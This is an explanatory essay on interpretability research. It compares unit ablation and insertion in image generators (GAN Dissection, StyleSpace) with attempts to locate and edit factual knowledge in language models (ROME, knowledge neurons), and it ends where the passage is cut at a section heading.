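# Whether facts in language models are localised to neurons, as objects are to units in image generators

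## What is being compared: image units and stored facts

Two of the best-known findings in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, concern where a network stores content. *GAN Dissection* (Bau and colleagues, 2018) reported that small sets of units in an image generator cause the trees in its pictures. Forcing those units to zero removes trees, and forcing them to a high value adds trees. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced a language model's factual predictions to its feed-forward layers, then edited the weights of one such layer so that a model that had placed the Space Needle in Seattle placed it in Paris. Both findings can seem to show which neurons store something, but whether the second does depends on what the two kinds of network consist of and on what "store" means.

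### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both generated images and photographs, and scores how likely each one is to be a photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart, and the generator to raise the scores of its own images. After training, researchers study only the generator, which can now produce plausible images of churches or kitchens, depending on the photographs used in training.

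Generators of this kind are mostly stacks of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer holds its activations as a grid of positions, with many numbers at each position. A channel is one of those numbers taken at every position. The layer computes a channel by applying the same small set of weights at each position, so a local pattern produces the same response wherever it lies. The resulting activation map shows roughly where the channel is strong. For example, a layer with 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid has 512 maps of 64 numbers each. Here, "unit" means one channel.

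The grid lines up with the finished picture, and much of the image work depends on this. An experimenter can enlarge a unit's map to the size of the image and check how far its bright area coincides with the trees. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, calls the general method network dissection. It measures how well individual neurons (called units here) in a vision network align with concepts that a person would recognise. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, studied interpretable units both in networks that classify scenes and in GANs that synthesise them. The grid also makes experiments easy to judge, because an experimenter can force a unit to zero in the left half of a picture and use the right half as a control.

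### Language models

A GPT-style transformer predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In Mounk's interview *David Bau on How Artificial Intelligence Works*, Bau describes the task as a choice among something like 50,000 options, made on the basis of all the preceding words. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each token position, and each layer adds to it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, with *i* for the position and *l* for the layer:

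$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The running vector *h* is the residual stream. The attention term *a* draws on the vectors at position *i* and at all earlier positions, which makes attention the only route by which information moves from one token to another. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, contributes *m* and processes each position separately:

$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

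Here *x* is a normalised copy of the stream after attention has added its term, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that suppresses negative values. A neuron is one coordinate of the list that σ produces. If row *j* of *W_fc* is the vector *w_j^in* and column *j* of *W_proj* is the vector *w_j^out*, then neuron *j* has the activation

$$k_j = \sigma(w_j^{in}\cdot x), \qquad\text{and}\qquad m = \sum_j k_j\, w_j^{out}$$

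A neuron amounts to a pair of weight vectors. The input weights determine when it switches on, and the output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. The term is used inconsistently, which causes confusion. In a lecture on 10 February 2026, for example, Bau used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the residual stream, about 1,000 to 10,000 of which represent a word, depending on the model.

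Units and neurons are reasonable counterparts, since each is a single coordinate with its own incoming and outgoing weights. But a neuron's activations are one number per token instead of a map over an image, and a fact has no outline in a sentence to compare them with.

A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Experimenters give the model a prompt containing the subject and relation and measure the probability of the object as the next word. A single prompt is a weak test, because a model can give different answers to different prompts about the same fact. Bau describes how fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can make a model complete the sentence about the Space Needle's city with "Rome" but still answer "Seattle" when asked which city to visit to see the tower. A stored fact is therefore a pattern of behaviour across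 many prompts, and a claim to have located one depends on which prompts the experimenter used.

Geva and colleagues (2021) describe the feed-forward layer as a memory in which each neuron's input weights act as a key and its output weights as the value that the key retrieves. This view matches the sum over neurons above. Meng and colleagues note that they instead treat the matrix *W_proj* as a linear associative memory, in which the key is the entire list of activations *k* and the matrix maps it to a value *v* = *W_proj k*.

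A layer can store facts that can be edited separately even when no neuron stores any one of them. Suppose a layer has three neurons and stores three facts, with the keys (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). These are linearly independent, so some matrix *W* returns the correct value for each. Each neuron takes part in two facts, so zeroing it damages both. Yet an editor can replace the first value, *v₁*, with a new one, *v\**, by adding (*v\** − *v₁*)*uᵀ* to *W*, where *u* = ½(1, 1, −1). The other two values stay exactly the same, because *u* has a dot product of 1 with the first key and 0 with the other two. This edit changes the output weights of all three neurons. Bau points out that real layers hold more facts than they have dimensions, so an edit to one association disturbs others to some degree.

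He also concludes that a matrix of this sort can't be paged through like a dictionary, because it returns a value only for a key it is given. How to list its contents is a research problem. If single neurons held single facts, going through the neurons one at a time would produce the list.

### Three senses of "localised"

Researchers who call a fact localised may mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

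Representational localisation means that the information can be read from a small part of the model. The usual tool is a linear readout, which Bau (2026) defines as a weighted sum of activations, perhaps with a threshold. He says that people take the information to be there if the readout is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time. If a readout from five neurons works on new examples, those five are enough to read the information from, but five others might work as well. Showing that the information is mainly in the chosen five requires comparing them with other sets of the same size, using the same readout.

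Causal localisation means that intervening on a small part of the model changes its behaviour in the specific way expected. Ablation, which sets chosen activations to zero or another fixed value, tests whether the part is necessary. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, tests whether the part is sufficient to transfer the answer. The two tests can give different results. If two groups of neurons each supply the same answer, ablating either group alone may change nothing, even though patching either one alone would transfer the answer.

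Editable localisation means that changing the weights of a small part of the model changes the targeted knowledge and little else. The model must produce the new fact even when the prompt is reworded, and unrelated facts must stay the same. A claim about a particular region also requires comparing it with other regions, using the same editing procedure and the same limit on how much the weights can change. If an edit works equally well in layers 15 and 25, its success in layer 15 is little evidence that the fact is localised there.

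None of the three can substitute for another. Bau illustrates the difference between reading and use with a pair of sentences he gives his students, one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal and one about the footballer Megan Rapinoe, both ending "plays the sport of". He expects the model's state at the word "plays" to differ between them and probably to contain something about the sport. Copying that state from Rapinoe's sentence into O'Neal's does not change the answer to soccer, but copying the state at the end of the name does, from about layer 10 on. A readout trained at "plays" might well identify the sport, even though the information it reads has little effect on the answer on its own.

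It is no safer to infer from causal evidence that a fact can be edited in the same place. A patch changes an activation in one run, while an edit changes a weight for every run, and an activation that is decisive at layer 15 may be produced jointly by weights in many earlier layers. A successful edit also doesn't show where the old fact was stored. For example, changing the last layer to write "Paris" whenever the residual stream contains a representation of the Space Needle would alter the model's answers but leave the components that supplied "Seattle" untouched.

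Each claim also needs a stated unit (what is counted) and a budget (how many are allowed), because the same change can be small in one unit and large in another. An edit made with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, is small when counted in matrices or directions, since it changes one matrix and all the changes run parallel to a single vector. It is large when counted in weights because, as Bau tells his class, it changes every weight in the matrix. In a causal-tracing experiment, the experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores one clean state at a time, but each state is a full vector of a thousand or more coordinates. "Twenty units" in an image generator and "one layer" in a language model are therefore not directly comparable amounts.

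### What could carry over

Three different things might transfer from the image result to stored facts, and they need not transfer together.

The least ambitious part of the comparison is the method, which is to set an internal activation to a chosen value and watch the output. The operation transfers easily to language models, since in code it is one variable assignment, but whether the results mean anything is still open. It would support the method if most interventions did nothing and a few changed the output to exactly the predicted word. In a classroom demonstration, Bau copied the state at "Davis" from a sentence about the trumpeter Miles Davis into a sentence about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Copying it at the last layer left the answer as "cello", while copying it at around layer 12 or 13 changed the answer to "trumpet". He stresses that this is a single trial, though with some 50,000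 possible tokens the match is hard to attribute to luck. It would count against the method if random interventions of the same size had the same effect, or if the effect came from pushing the network into a state that it never enters on ordinary text. Side effects are easier to spot in image experiments, because a viewer sees at once whether removing a tree also damaged the building behind it. With text, the experimenter has to anticipate side effects and write prompts that test for them.

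A stronger claim is that some small region is decisive. Meng and colleagues proposed that a factual association is localised in the feed-forward modules, at middle layers, and at the last token of the subject's name. Evidence would support this if interventions there restored or destroyed the fact, across paraphrases, far more than interventions of the same size elsewhere. The claim would be weaker if several separate regions did equally well, or if the effect appeared only when many layers changed together. They also conjecture that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, so their proposal locates facts in a range of interchangeable layers, which is much less definite than a set of tree units. Bau himself said in February 2026 that most people believe the feed-forward layers store such memories, but that the hypothesis is "not totally proven".

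The strongest claim is that individual neurons encode facts, as individual units encode trees. In the abstract of a talk at Oxford, Bau (2021) asked whether a neuron encodes a meaningful signal on its own or is an arbitrary component of a vector space. Neuroscientists have long debated the same alternatives, which they call the neuron doctrine and population coding. The claim would be supported for facts if ablating a handful of neurons removed one fact in all its phrasings while leaving related facts intact, and activating those neurons brought the fact back. The neurons would also have to outperform random directions in the same layer, since otherwise a neuron is just one convenient axis among many. Evidence against the claim would be neurons that serve many unrelated facts, or different neurons for different wordings of the same fact. The three-neuron layer above would fail this test but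 pass any reasonable test for a decisive region.

Image units and facts also differ in a way that no experiment on neurons can change. A tree unit responds to trees in general, while "The Space Needle is in Seattle" links one particular thing to another. The closest counterpart to a tree unit in a language model would be a neuron for the Space Needle, or for cities, and finding one would not show that the neuron stores the link between the tower and its city.

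People readily make the comparison partly because the two lines of work share an author, David Bau. ML Anthology's *Bau, David* page lists *GAN Dissection* and *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), and Bau was joint first author of the ROME paper with Kevin Meng. ROME also takes its rule for inserting an association from the 2020 paper on image generators.

Shared authorship does not mean that the claims are the same. In a later conversation, the podcast host Mounk described the editing work to Bau as changing "very specific neurons" until a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Bau agreed, but then described it differently. He said that in some network architectures, many individual neurons are meaningful and have causal effects, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand. But he said most people in the field now think in terms of "vector spaces rather than just sets of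 neurons", and he described a change along one vector as one neural layer away from a change to one neuron. In that answer, he did not name the architectures or compare image generators with language models.

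## Switching units on and off in image generators

The tree units come from experiments on a generator cut in two. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, picked one layer and treated everything up to it as a function *h* and everything after it as a function *f*:

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r)$$

Here *z* is the input list of random numbers, *r* is the complete set of activations at the chosen layer, and *x* is the picture. Since *f* makes the picture from *r* alone, *r* must contain the information about every tree in it. They therefore asked only whether the layer's units divide into a small group on which the trees mainly depend and a large remainder that hardly affects them.

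The networks were Progressive GANs that produce 256 × 256 pixel images, with a separate generator for each type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. The layers that matter most have 512 units each. The work had two stages, finding the units whose maps coincide with an object and then forcing those units off and on.

### Matching units to objects

To score a unit against the tables in a picture, Bau and colleagues kept only the pixels of its enlarged map where the activation exceeded a threshold. A separate segmentation network, which labels the objects in an image, marked the pixels that show a table. The score is the area that the two masks share divided by the area that they cover together, known as intersection over union (IoU):

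$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the unit's mask *A* covers 100 pixels, the table mask *B* covers 120, and 55 pixels lie in both. Together the masks cover 100 + 120 − 55 = 165 pixels, so the score is 55/165, or 0.33. The real measurement averages the overlap and the combined area over many generated pictures before dividing, so a chance overlap in one picture has little effect. Each unit-object pair has its own threshold, chosen so that the unit's mask gives the most information about the object's mask on a separate set of pictures.

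A score of 0.33 is high for this work. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit reached 0.34 for tables of different colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles. A unit in a generator of living rooms reached 0.29 for sofas. In the charts of what each layer contains, a unit needed only an IoU above 0.05 and more than 75% of pixels classified correctly to count as a match. Two masks of 100 and 110 pixels that share only 10 have an IoU of exactly 0.05. A unit that "matches" sofas may therefore be active over many things that are not sofas.

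Human raters accepted most of the confident automatic labels for units they could name themselves. They looked at the pictures that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, and agreed on a word for 201 units. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those 201, and most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. The raters had no consistent word for the other 311 units, which were a majority of the layer.

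Units that match objects appear in the middle of the network. The living-room generator has 14 internal convolutional layers. The first has almost no such units, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling, while layers 4 to 7 have many. From layer 10 onwards, units match materials, edges and colours instead. Even before any intervention, there was little sign of one unit per object, because many units in the same layer match the same thing. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in layer 3 match tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room generator, 65 units in layer 4 match sofas.

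### Forcing units off and on

A unit can be active where trees appear without causing them, so Bau and colleagues tested for causes with two interventions. In ablation, they set a set of units to zero at chosen positions, which gives a picture *x_a*. In insertion, they set the same units to a constant *k*, which gives a picture *x_i*. For a door, *k* is each unit's average activation at positions where the generator normally draws doors, so insertion at least puts the units in a state that also occurs without intervention.

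The average causal effect of a set of units *U* on an object class *c* is the difference between the two results:

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

The function *s_c* indicates whether the object is present at a position, and the average runs over pictures and positions. Dividing by how common the object normally is makes rare and common classes comparable. If trees normally fill 20% of the picture, 8% after ablation and 50% after insertion, the effect is (0.50 − 0.08)/0.20 = 2.1. But the effect would also be 2.1 if ablation left the trees at 20% and insertion raised them to 62%. The separate results for ablation and insertion matter more, because the combined number can't show whether the units are necessary for the object.

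Choosing the units is a search problem, since a layer of 512 has more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20. The method gives each unit a dial, α_u, between 0 and 1. At 0 the intervention leaves the unit alone, at 1 it forces the unit completely, and in between it does so partially. Gradient descent then adjusts all 512 dials together to minimise

$$-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$$

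The first term favours a large effect on the object. The second pushes the dials down, so a unit keeps a high value only if it adds enough to the effect. Each dial starts at a value proportional to its unit's IoU with the object, and at the end the experimenters keep the 20 highest and set the rest to zero. They fixed the number at 20 to compare classes and models on equal terms, so it doesn't measure how many units an object depends on. They chose one set of units for each class and generator and used it on every picture, so they couldn't pick units to suit a particular image.

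In a generator of conference rooms, ablating the 20 units for people removed most of the people, and ablating the sets for curtains and windows worked about as well. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues later measured the effect on trees. They ablated the 20 units with the highest tree IoU in layer 4 of a church generator, without the search over dials, and the area of trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is the best-known example of the method, and it left nearly half of the tree area in place.

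The 2018 paper's clearest control concerns visual glitches. A person could pick out 20 glitch-causing units in about ten minutes by looking at the pictures that most activated each unit. When Bau and colleagues zeroed these units, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fell from 43.16 to 27.14. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower score means more realistic pictures. Zeroing 20 random units left the FID at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% when random units were zeroed. The improvement therefore seems to depend on which units are zeroed. The test used pictures on which the glitch units were highly active, so the gain on an average picture is probably smaller.

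### Objects that resist

Tables and chairs in conference rooms became smaller and sparser when their 20 units were ablated, but they rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing tables and chairs in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows only shrank or became fewer, or the generator replaced them with something similar, such as a painting. In *On the Units of GANs*, a short version of the same work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) wrote of the tables and chairs that not every object has a simple causal encoding.

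They suggest that an object is harder to remove when the generator has learned less choice about including it. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the training photographs offered few examples without them. Redundancy would produce the same result. If 65 units in a layer match sofas, ablating 20 may leave enough to draw one. The 2020 paper has some evidence of redundancy for windows. In a kitchen generator, a simple threshold on one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. Yet the generator also drew large windows when that unit was inactive, and Bau and colleagues took this as a sign that other units could produce them.

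Whether insertion works also depends on where in the picture it is tried. Setting 20 door units to the door constant at one position on a church produced a door whose size, colour and alignment suited the building. This worked particularly well where there was already a window. The same setting produced no door in the sky or on a tree. To find where in the network the door disappeared, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion at layer 4 changed each later layer. The changes peaked at layer 12 and were larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers can evidently cancel a door that doesn't fit its surroundings, but Bau and colleagues did not determine how.

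Turning on the door units at one position may change nothing even though the same units cause doors a few positions away, so a failed insertion does not prove that the units are unrelated to doors. Similarly, if forcing a neuron on in one language-model prompt changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the neuron has no part in a fact.

The segmentation network is another weak point, because all the scores rely on it. When Bau and colleagues applied the method to an older generator whose bedrooms were badly distorted, the network labelled parts of them "sky" and "buildings". To deal with this, the researchers excluded units that tend to be active on unrealistic pictures. The same problem could arise if an intervention made a picture unrealistic.

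These interventions leave the generator's weights unchanged, whereas the later work on rewriting a generative model edits them. They therefore provide evidence about causal localisation, not editable localisation.

### Whether the unit axes are special

An experimenter could measure along another direction in the same layer, such as the sum of two units, instead of measuring a single unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* no distinction between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. If that is right, a unit that seems to mean "bed" is not special, because almost any direction would seem to mean something too.

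One way to test this is to rotate the axes. Suppose one unit responds to beds and another to lamps. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, (bed + lamp)/√2 and (lamp − bed)/√2. These contain the same information as the old pair, and a network that first rotates them back will work exactly as before, but neither coordinate picks out beds on its own.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether individual units match concepts better than random directions do. They used a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, that recognises types of place. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of its last convolutional layer and counted how many different concepts matched at least one of the resulting directions, with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.04. The count fell by 80%, though it would be expected to stay about the same if units were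 no better than random directions at matching concepts. Smaller rotations lowered it less.

A longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. It also retrained the upper layers of a place classifier on the rotated or the original activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can thus do the task about equally well when its units make little sense to a person, so good performance is not evidence that the units are meaningful.

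The conflict with Szegedy and colleagues may come partly from how each group judged a unit. In the rotated network, some directions looked consistent when a person viewed only the images that activated them most, but the match was poorer when measured by IoU over the whole dataset. *GAN Dissection* reports the same problem with a unit that people labelled "sofa" from its top 20 pictures. Over 1,000 pictures, it was active mostly on ceilings.

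The rotation test compares units only with random directions, so a direction fitted to beds might match them better than any unit does. The test also used classifiers, so it does not directly establish that the axes of a generator are special. Training with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations at each layer, made the units much less interpretable. The authors suspect that rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training.

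The comparison with language models is also limited because the interpretable units in these studies belong to convolutional layers. A transformer's feed-forward layers are fully connected, so every neuron takes input from all coordinates of the incoming vector. Image classifiers often end in a few fully connected layers, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that hidden neurons there tend to respond to a variety of concepts. Its visualisations of one such neuron repeatedly blended a yellow dog with a bathtub. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, could produce neurons like this. A transformer's neurons may resemble these more than they resemble the tree units, but a few visualisations from an image classifier aren't enough to show that.

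### The dispute over selective units

Even a unit with a clear meaning might not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit is for one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The researchers then ablated units one at a time. Ablating selective units did not do the most damage, though it should have if the networks relied mainly on those units. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10,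 a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that this result depends on averaging over all classes. When they ablated a bed unit in a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 types of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

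Selection slightly inflates these figures, because the worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some drop. But two other results make chance an unlikely explanation. The worst-hit classes usually matched what the unit seemed to respond to. And when Zhou and colleagues ablated the ten most informative units for a class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average, while ablating random units made a negligible difference. They also confirmed the original finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from ablating it, though it does predict the damage to the worst-hit class.

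In a 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues tested whether a small set of units is also enough on its own to recognise a type of scene. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper classifier, by how much each one mattered for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The table gives the results for larger sets.

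| Units removed, of 512 | Ski resort against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units were nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The ranking was based on training images and accuracy was measured on new ones, so the result does not come from choosing units to fit the test. On average across all 365 classes, removing the top 20 units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

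But the network also uses these 20 units for other scenes. Choosing the top 20 units for each of 365 classes means making 7,300 selections from 512 units, so on average each unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. The four best units for ski resorts also respond to ordinary things that many scenes contain. The network recognises a ski resort by combining units that it uses elsewhere, so a small set of units can be decisive even if no single unit represents "ski resort". Facts could share neurons in the same way, as they do in the three-neuron layer described earlier.

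A later paper, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), argued that reliance on ablating single units could explain the conflicting results in this literature. Such ablations measure how much a trained network uses its selective units, but cannot show whether it needed to learn them. The rotated AlexNet suggests that other arrangements could have worked as well.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster, as more units were ablated, than networks trained on true labels. Learning that the Space Needle is in Seattle is closer to memorising a label than to learning what trees look like, so a language model's facts might depend more heavily on particular neurons, but the result doesn't show that any unit holds an item. The experiment measured how much random damage a network can take, and a network that spread each memorised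 item thinly over many units could be just as fragile.

### Single channels in StyleGAN2

The strongest evidence for individual units comes from a different generator, StyleGAN2, which has a style parameter for each channel that controls how strongly the channel's activations vary. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) changed these parameters one at a time. To find channels with a local effect, they computed which parts of a picture would change if the parameter changed, and compared those parts with the regions labelled by a segmentation network. They counted a channel as locally active if its effect fell mainly on the same region in most of 1,000 pictures.

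In a generator of portraits, 1,871 of 6,048 channels (31%) passed this test, compared with 15% in a generator of cars and 8% in a generator of bedrooms. Some channels gave very fine control. For example, among four channels that affect the ear, different ones changed whether the ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring.

Wu and colleagues then started with attributes and looked for the channels that control them. For each of 26 facial attributes, they ranked channels by how consistently their values in portraits with that attribute differed from the average, then inspected the top 30 by eye. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own, with exactly one each for grey hair, black hair and gender. They found none for the other ten, which include high cheekbones, youth and chubbiness. These attributes tend to occur with other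 changes in a face, which may be why no single channel isolates them.

Wu and colleagues also compared single channels with two earlier methods that change an attribute by adjusting many channels together. For the same change in gender, grey hair or lipstick, the single channels altered other attributes less. This is a harder test than comparison with a random rotation, because the earlier methods' directions were meant to control something. It still doesn't show that one channel is better than the best combination of channels, since the earlier methods searched different internal spaces of the network, and Wu and colleagues left combinations of channels to future work. StyleGAN2's design may also favour single channels. It adjusts each channel through a separate parameter, whereas each coordinate of the earlier spaces affects a whole layer at once, and Wu and colleagues say this is why those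 coordinates mix several attributes.

### How far the vision evidence goes

These studies date from 2013 to 2020, and nearly all of their networks are convolutional. In the convolutional layers of some scene classifiers, units match visual concepts much more often than random directions do. In scene generators, many kinds of object have a fixed set of 20 units, out of 512 in a middle layer, whose ablation removes much of the object across many pictures and leaves most of the rest intact. Switching on the set for doors can also add a door where the surroundings allow it. In StyleGAN2, a single channel can sometimes control one attribute of a face. The evidence does not show that each object has its own unit, because objects usually depend on several units and a generator can sometimes draw an object while a unit that matches it is inactive.

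## Neurons picked out by attribution: the knowledge-neuron studies

Researchers looking for a fact in a language model have no picture to compare a neuron's activations with, so they need another way to choose candidate neurons. The knowledge-neuron studies use attribution, which scores each neuron by how much it contributes to the probability of the correct answer. They build on an earlier finding that people can often describe what activates a feed-forward neuron.

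### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer and found the 25 passages in the training text that most activated each one. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron, and between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted some pattern.

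In layers 1 to 9 the patterns mostly concern wording. One neuron in the first layer responds to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in higher layers depend more on meaning, and one neuron in layer 16 responds to passages about television shows. But the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so few neurons had a single clear meaning. The top 25 passages can also be misleading, as the top 20 pictures were for the "sofa" unit that was mostly active on ceilings.

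These patterns describe a neuron's key. To interpret its value, Geva and colleagues multiplied the output weights by the matrix *E* that the model uses to score words, and converted the scores to probabilities:

$$p_j = \text{softmax}(w_j^{out}\cdot E)$$

If a neuron works as a small memory, the top word in *p_j* should be the word that comes next in the passage that activates the neuron most. This almost never happens in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rises to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the great majority of neurons still don't match. Requiring the exact word is a strict test, and some neurons do impressively well. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", and that word comes next in 92% of the 50 passages that activate the neuron most.

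A layer's output rarely comes from one neuron. A typical input activates 10% to 50% of the layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any neuron in it. The results support treating a layer as a memory that combines many entries. They do not show that an entry can hold a fact, because the patterns the students described were phrases and topics.

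### Scoring neurons for a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for facts in BERT, an older transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), a typical prompt is "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They scored the neurons at the position of the blank.

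Let *P*(*c*) be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter holds neuron *j* at the value *c*, and let *k_j* be its normal activation. The neuron's score is

$$\text{Attr}_j = k_j\int_0^1 P'(\alpha k_j)\,d\alpha = P(k_j) - P(0)$$

The integral is an integrated gradient. The method raises the neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the resulting changes in the answer's probability. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total is the answer's probability at the normal activation minus its probability at zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.15. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* notes that the calculation takes a lot of compute, which limits its use in models with millions of neurons.

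For each prompt, they then kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. A neuron could pass this test because it helps with the grammar of one sentence, so they repeated the calculation on about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that passed on most of them. They set the required share of phrasings at 70% to begin with, then adjusted it for each relation in steps of five percentage points until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

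The procedure left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This number depends partly on the settings chosen, as does the 20 units per object in the image work. The filter removes neurons that help with only one wording of a fact, but it would keep a neuron that helps with every prompt, whatever the fact. To check for such neurons, Dai and colleagues counted the neurons that pairs of facts had in common. The table compares their method with a baseline that ranks neurons by activation alone.

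| Measure | Attribution | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Attribution picks out about four neurons for each fact. Facts with different relations share almost none of these neurons, so few of them are general-purpose. But two facts with the same relation share more than one, which suggests that some of the neurons are tied to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than to a particular subject, such as Ireland.

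### How much the suppression test shows

The percentages in the table are relative changes. A 29% cut would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to about 0.43, and it would often still be BERT's first choice. Later papers sometimes describe the result more strongly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), for example, defines knowledge neurons as ones whose suppression prevents the model from expressing a fact.

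Some of the drop also comes from how the neurons were selected. A neuron gets a high score because zeroing it lowers the probability of the answer, so zeroing several such neurons together should usually lower it too. Dai and colleagues do not describe using separate prompts for selecting the neurons and testing them. The baseline neurons were selected by activation instead, so the gap between 29% and 1% is less informative than it looks.

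Dai and colleagues also ran a test on new text, which avoids this problem. They collected web passages that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and blanked out the object. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages, against 0.019 on passages that mention only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital reached 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination. The neurons therefore respond to more than the two names appearing together. However, the comparison does not include sentences about other countries' capitals, so neurons for capitals in general could produce the same result.

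Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts. They took a fact's neurons, dropped those shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation, then subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output weights of the rest and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction for 34.4% of facts, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. But most random neurons may be nearly inactive on the prompt, in which case changing their output weights would have little effect. A stricter control would be to edit neurons that belong to other facts but are as active on the prompt as the fact's own.

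The clearest sign of specificity in "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" comes from a test on a whole relation, place of birth. The researchers zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons identified most often across birthplace facts. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 106.6% on birthplace prompts and by 1.1% on other relations. This is the study's closest counterpart to removing trees from a picture, since "place of birth" is a general category, as "tree" is. The result doesn't show that the model keeps one person's birthplace in a few neurons.

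The method remains in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons associated with knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them to make a model less biased.

### The same procedure finds grammar

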